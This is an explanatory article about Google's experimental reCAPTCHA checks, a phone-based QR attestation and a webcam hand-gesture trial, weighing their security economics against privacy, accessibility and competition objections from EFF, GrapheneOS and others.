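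An attacker's cost per scan depends on how often each phone can be used. Suppose an attacker buys a second-hand phone for $50 and uses it for a year. At 100 scans a day, each scan costs about 0.14 cents, which is less than paid solvers charge for an ordinary CAPTCHA. At one scan a day, each costs about 14 cents. If Google blocked the phone after its first fraudulent order, that one scan would have cost $50. To enforce such limits, Google has to recognise a returning phone, or at least count its scans, which can conflict with privacy.

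Google reports that its customers have had 51 per cent fewer account takeovers on average. This figure is for software that connects information from a customer's whole visit, so it is not evidence about the QR code.

### People without an approved phone

The check excludes anyone whose smartphone is too old or who doesn't have one. It also excludes many people who have deliberately removed Google's software from their phones. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* cites LineageOS and /e/OS, two versions of Android without Google Play Services. Some people prefer such versions because Play Services sends data about the phone to Google and does not let users properly restrict this. A substitute called microG may work, but it still contacts Google's servers, though much less often, and can create a security risk.

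The check can also affect people at a desktop computer, because they need a second device to pass it. A post on the forum of GrapheneOS, another version of Android, makes this point under the title *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*. Someone who uses Linux on a PC may need an iPhone or an Android phone that Google has certified. To certify a phone, Google requires the manufacturer to include other Google products, such as Chrome. The post calls this "enormously anti-competitive". It also says Google's existing device check rejects GrapheneOS, even though it is more secure than the systems the check accepts. GrapheneOS has an interest in the matter, but the complaint about competition does not depend on which system is safer.

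In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, an article for the digital rights group EFF, Doctorow (2026) objects that websites will be able to block people for running independent versions of Android, which many chose to avoid trackers and advertisements. He recalls that the technical term for a browser is "user agent" because it is meant to act for its user. With remote attestation, a device sends somebody else evidence about its owner's choices.

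Google's support page now describes the check as experimental and says that anyone who cannot complete it can take a visual or audio challenge instead. An earlier copy of the page mentioned no alternatives. The change helps people without an approved phone but does not address the complaint about competition.

The alternatives also weaken the check, because a program can press the button for a visual challenge just as a person can. If the program passes 60 per cent of the time, the QR code adds little security unless Google makes the challenge harder or offers it only to visitors with a good risk score. Either measure would again make the website harder to use for people without an approved phone.

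### The hand-gesture trial

In the summer of 2026 Google was also testing a check in which visitors make gestures, such as a wave, in front of a camera. Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification* explains that the software analyses one or more short videos and locates 21 points on the hand. Biometric Update's *Google brings liveness detection to anti-bot verification* gives the aim as detecting "liveness", meaning that a living person is in front of the camera.

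The hand scan reverses the roles in a photo challenge, because Google's computer does the recognising and an attacker's program has to produce convincing pictures of a hand. That is a different problem from recognising a cat, but programs can already generate realistic images and video. The first version was not hard to defeat. James (2026) reported on 2 July, in *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan*, that testers had already got past it.

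People who have no camera or cannot make the gestures cannot use the check, and others may be unwilling to let a website's security service film them. Privacy Guides' *Google Wants to Scan Your Hand for its reCAPTCHA* (2026) points out that the camera may also record the visitor's face or private documents in the room. It adds that Google's documentation does not mention processing the video on the visitor's own device, so the pictures may go to Google.

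Google replies that it deletes the videos after the check, never links them to a person's identity, and does not record sound. It also says it uses them only for security and does not pass them on to other companies. These assurances cover the main objections, but visitors cannot verify them. Processing the video on the visitor's device and sending only the 21 points would require less trust, but it would also let an attacker send invented points.

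Visitors can refuse access to the camera. People who cannot perform the gestures get a visual or audio challenge instead (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA*). As with the QR code, the alternative lets more people use the website but gives attackers an easier way in.
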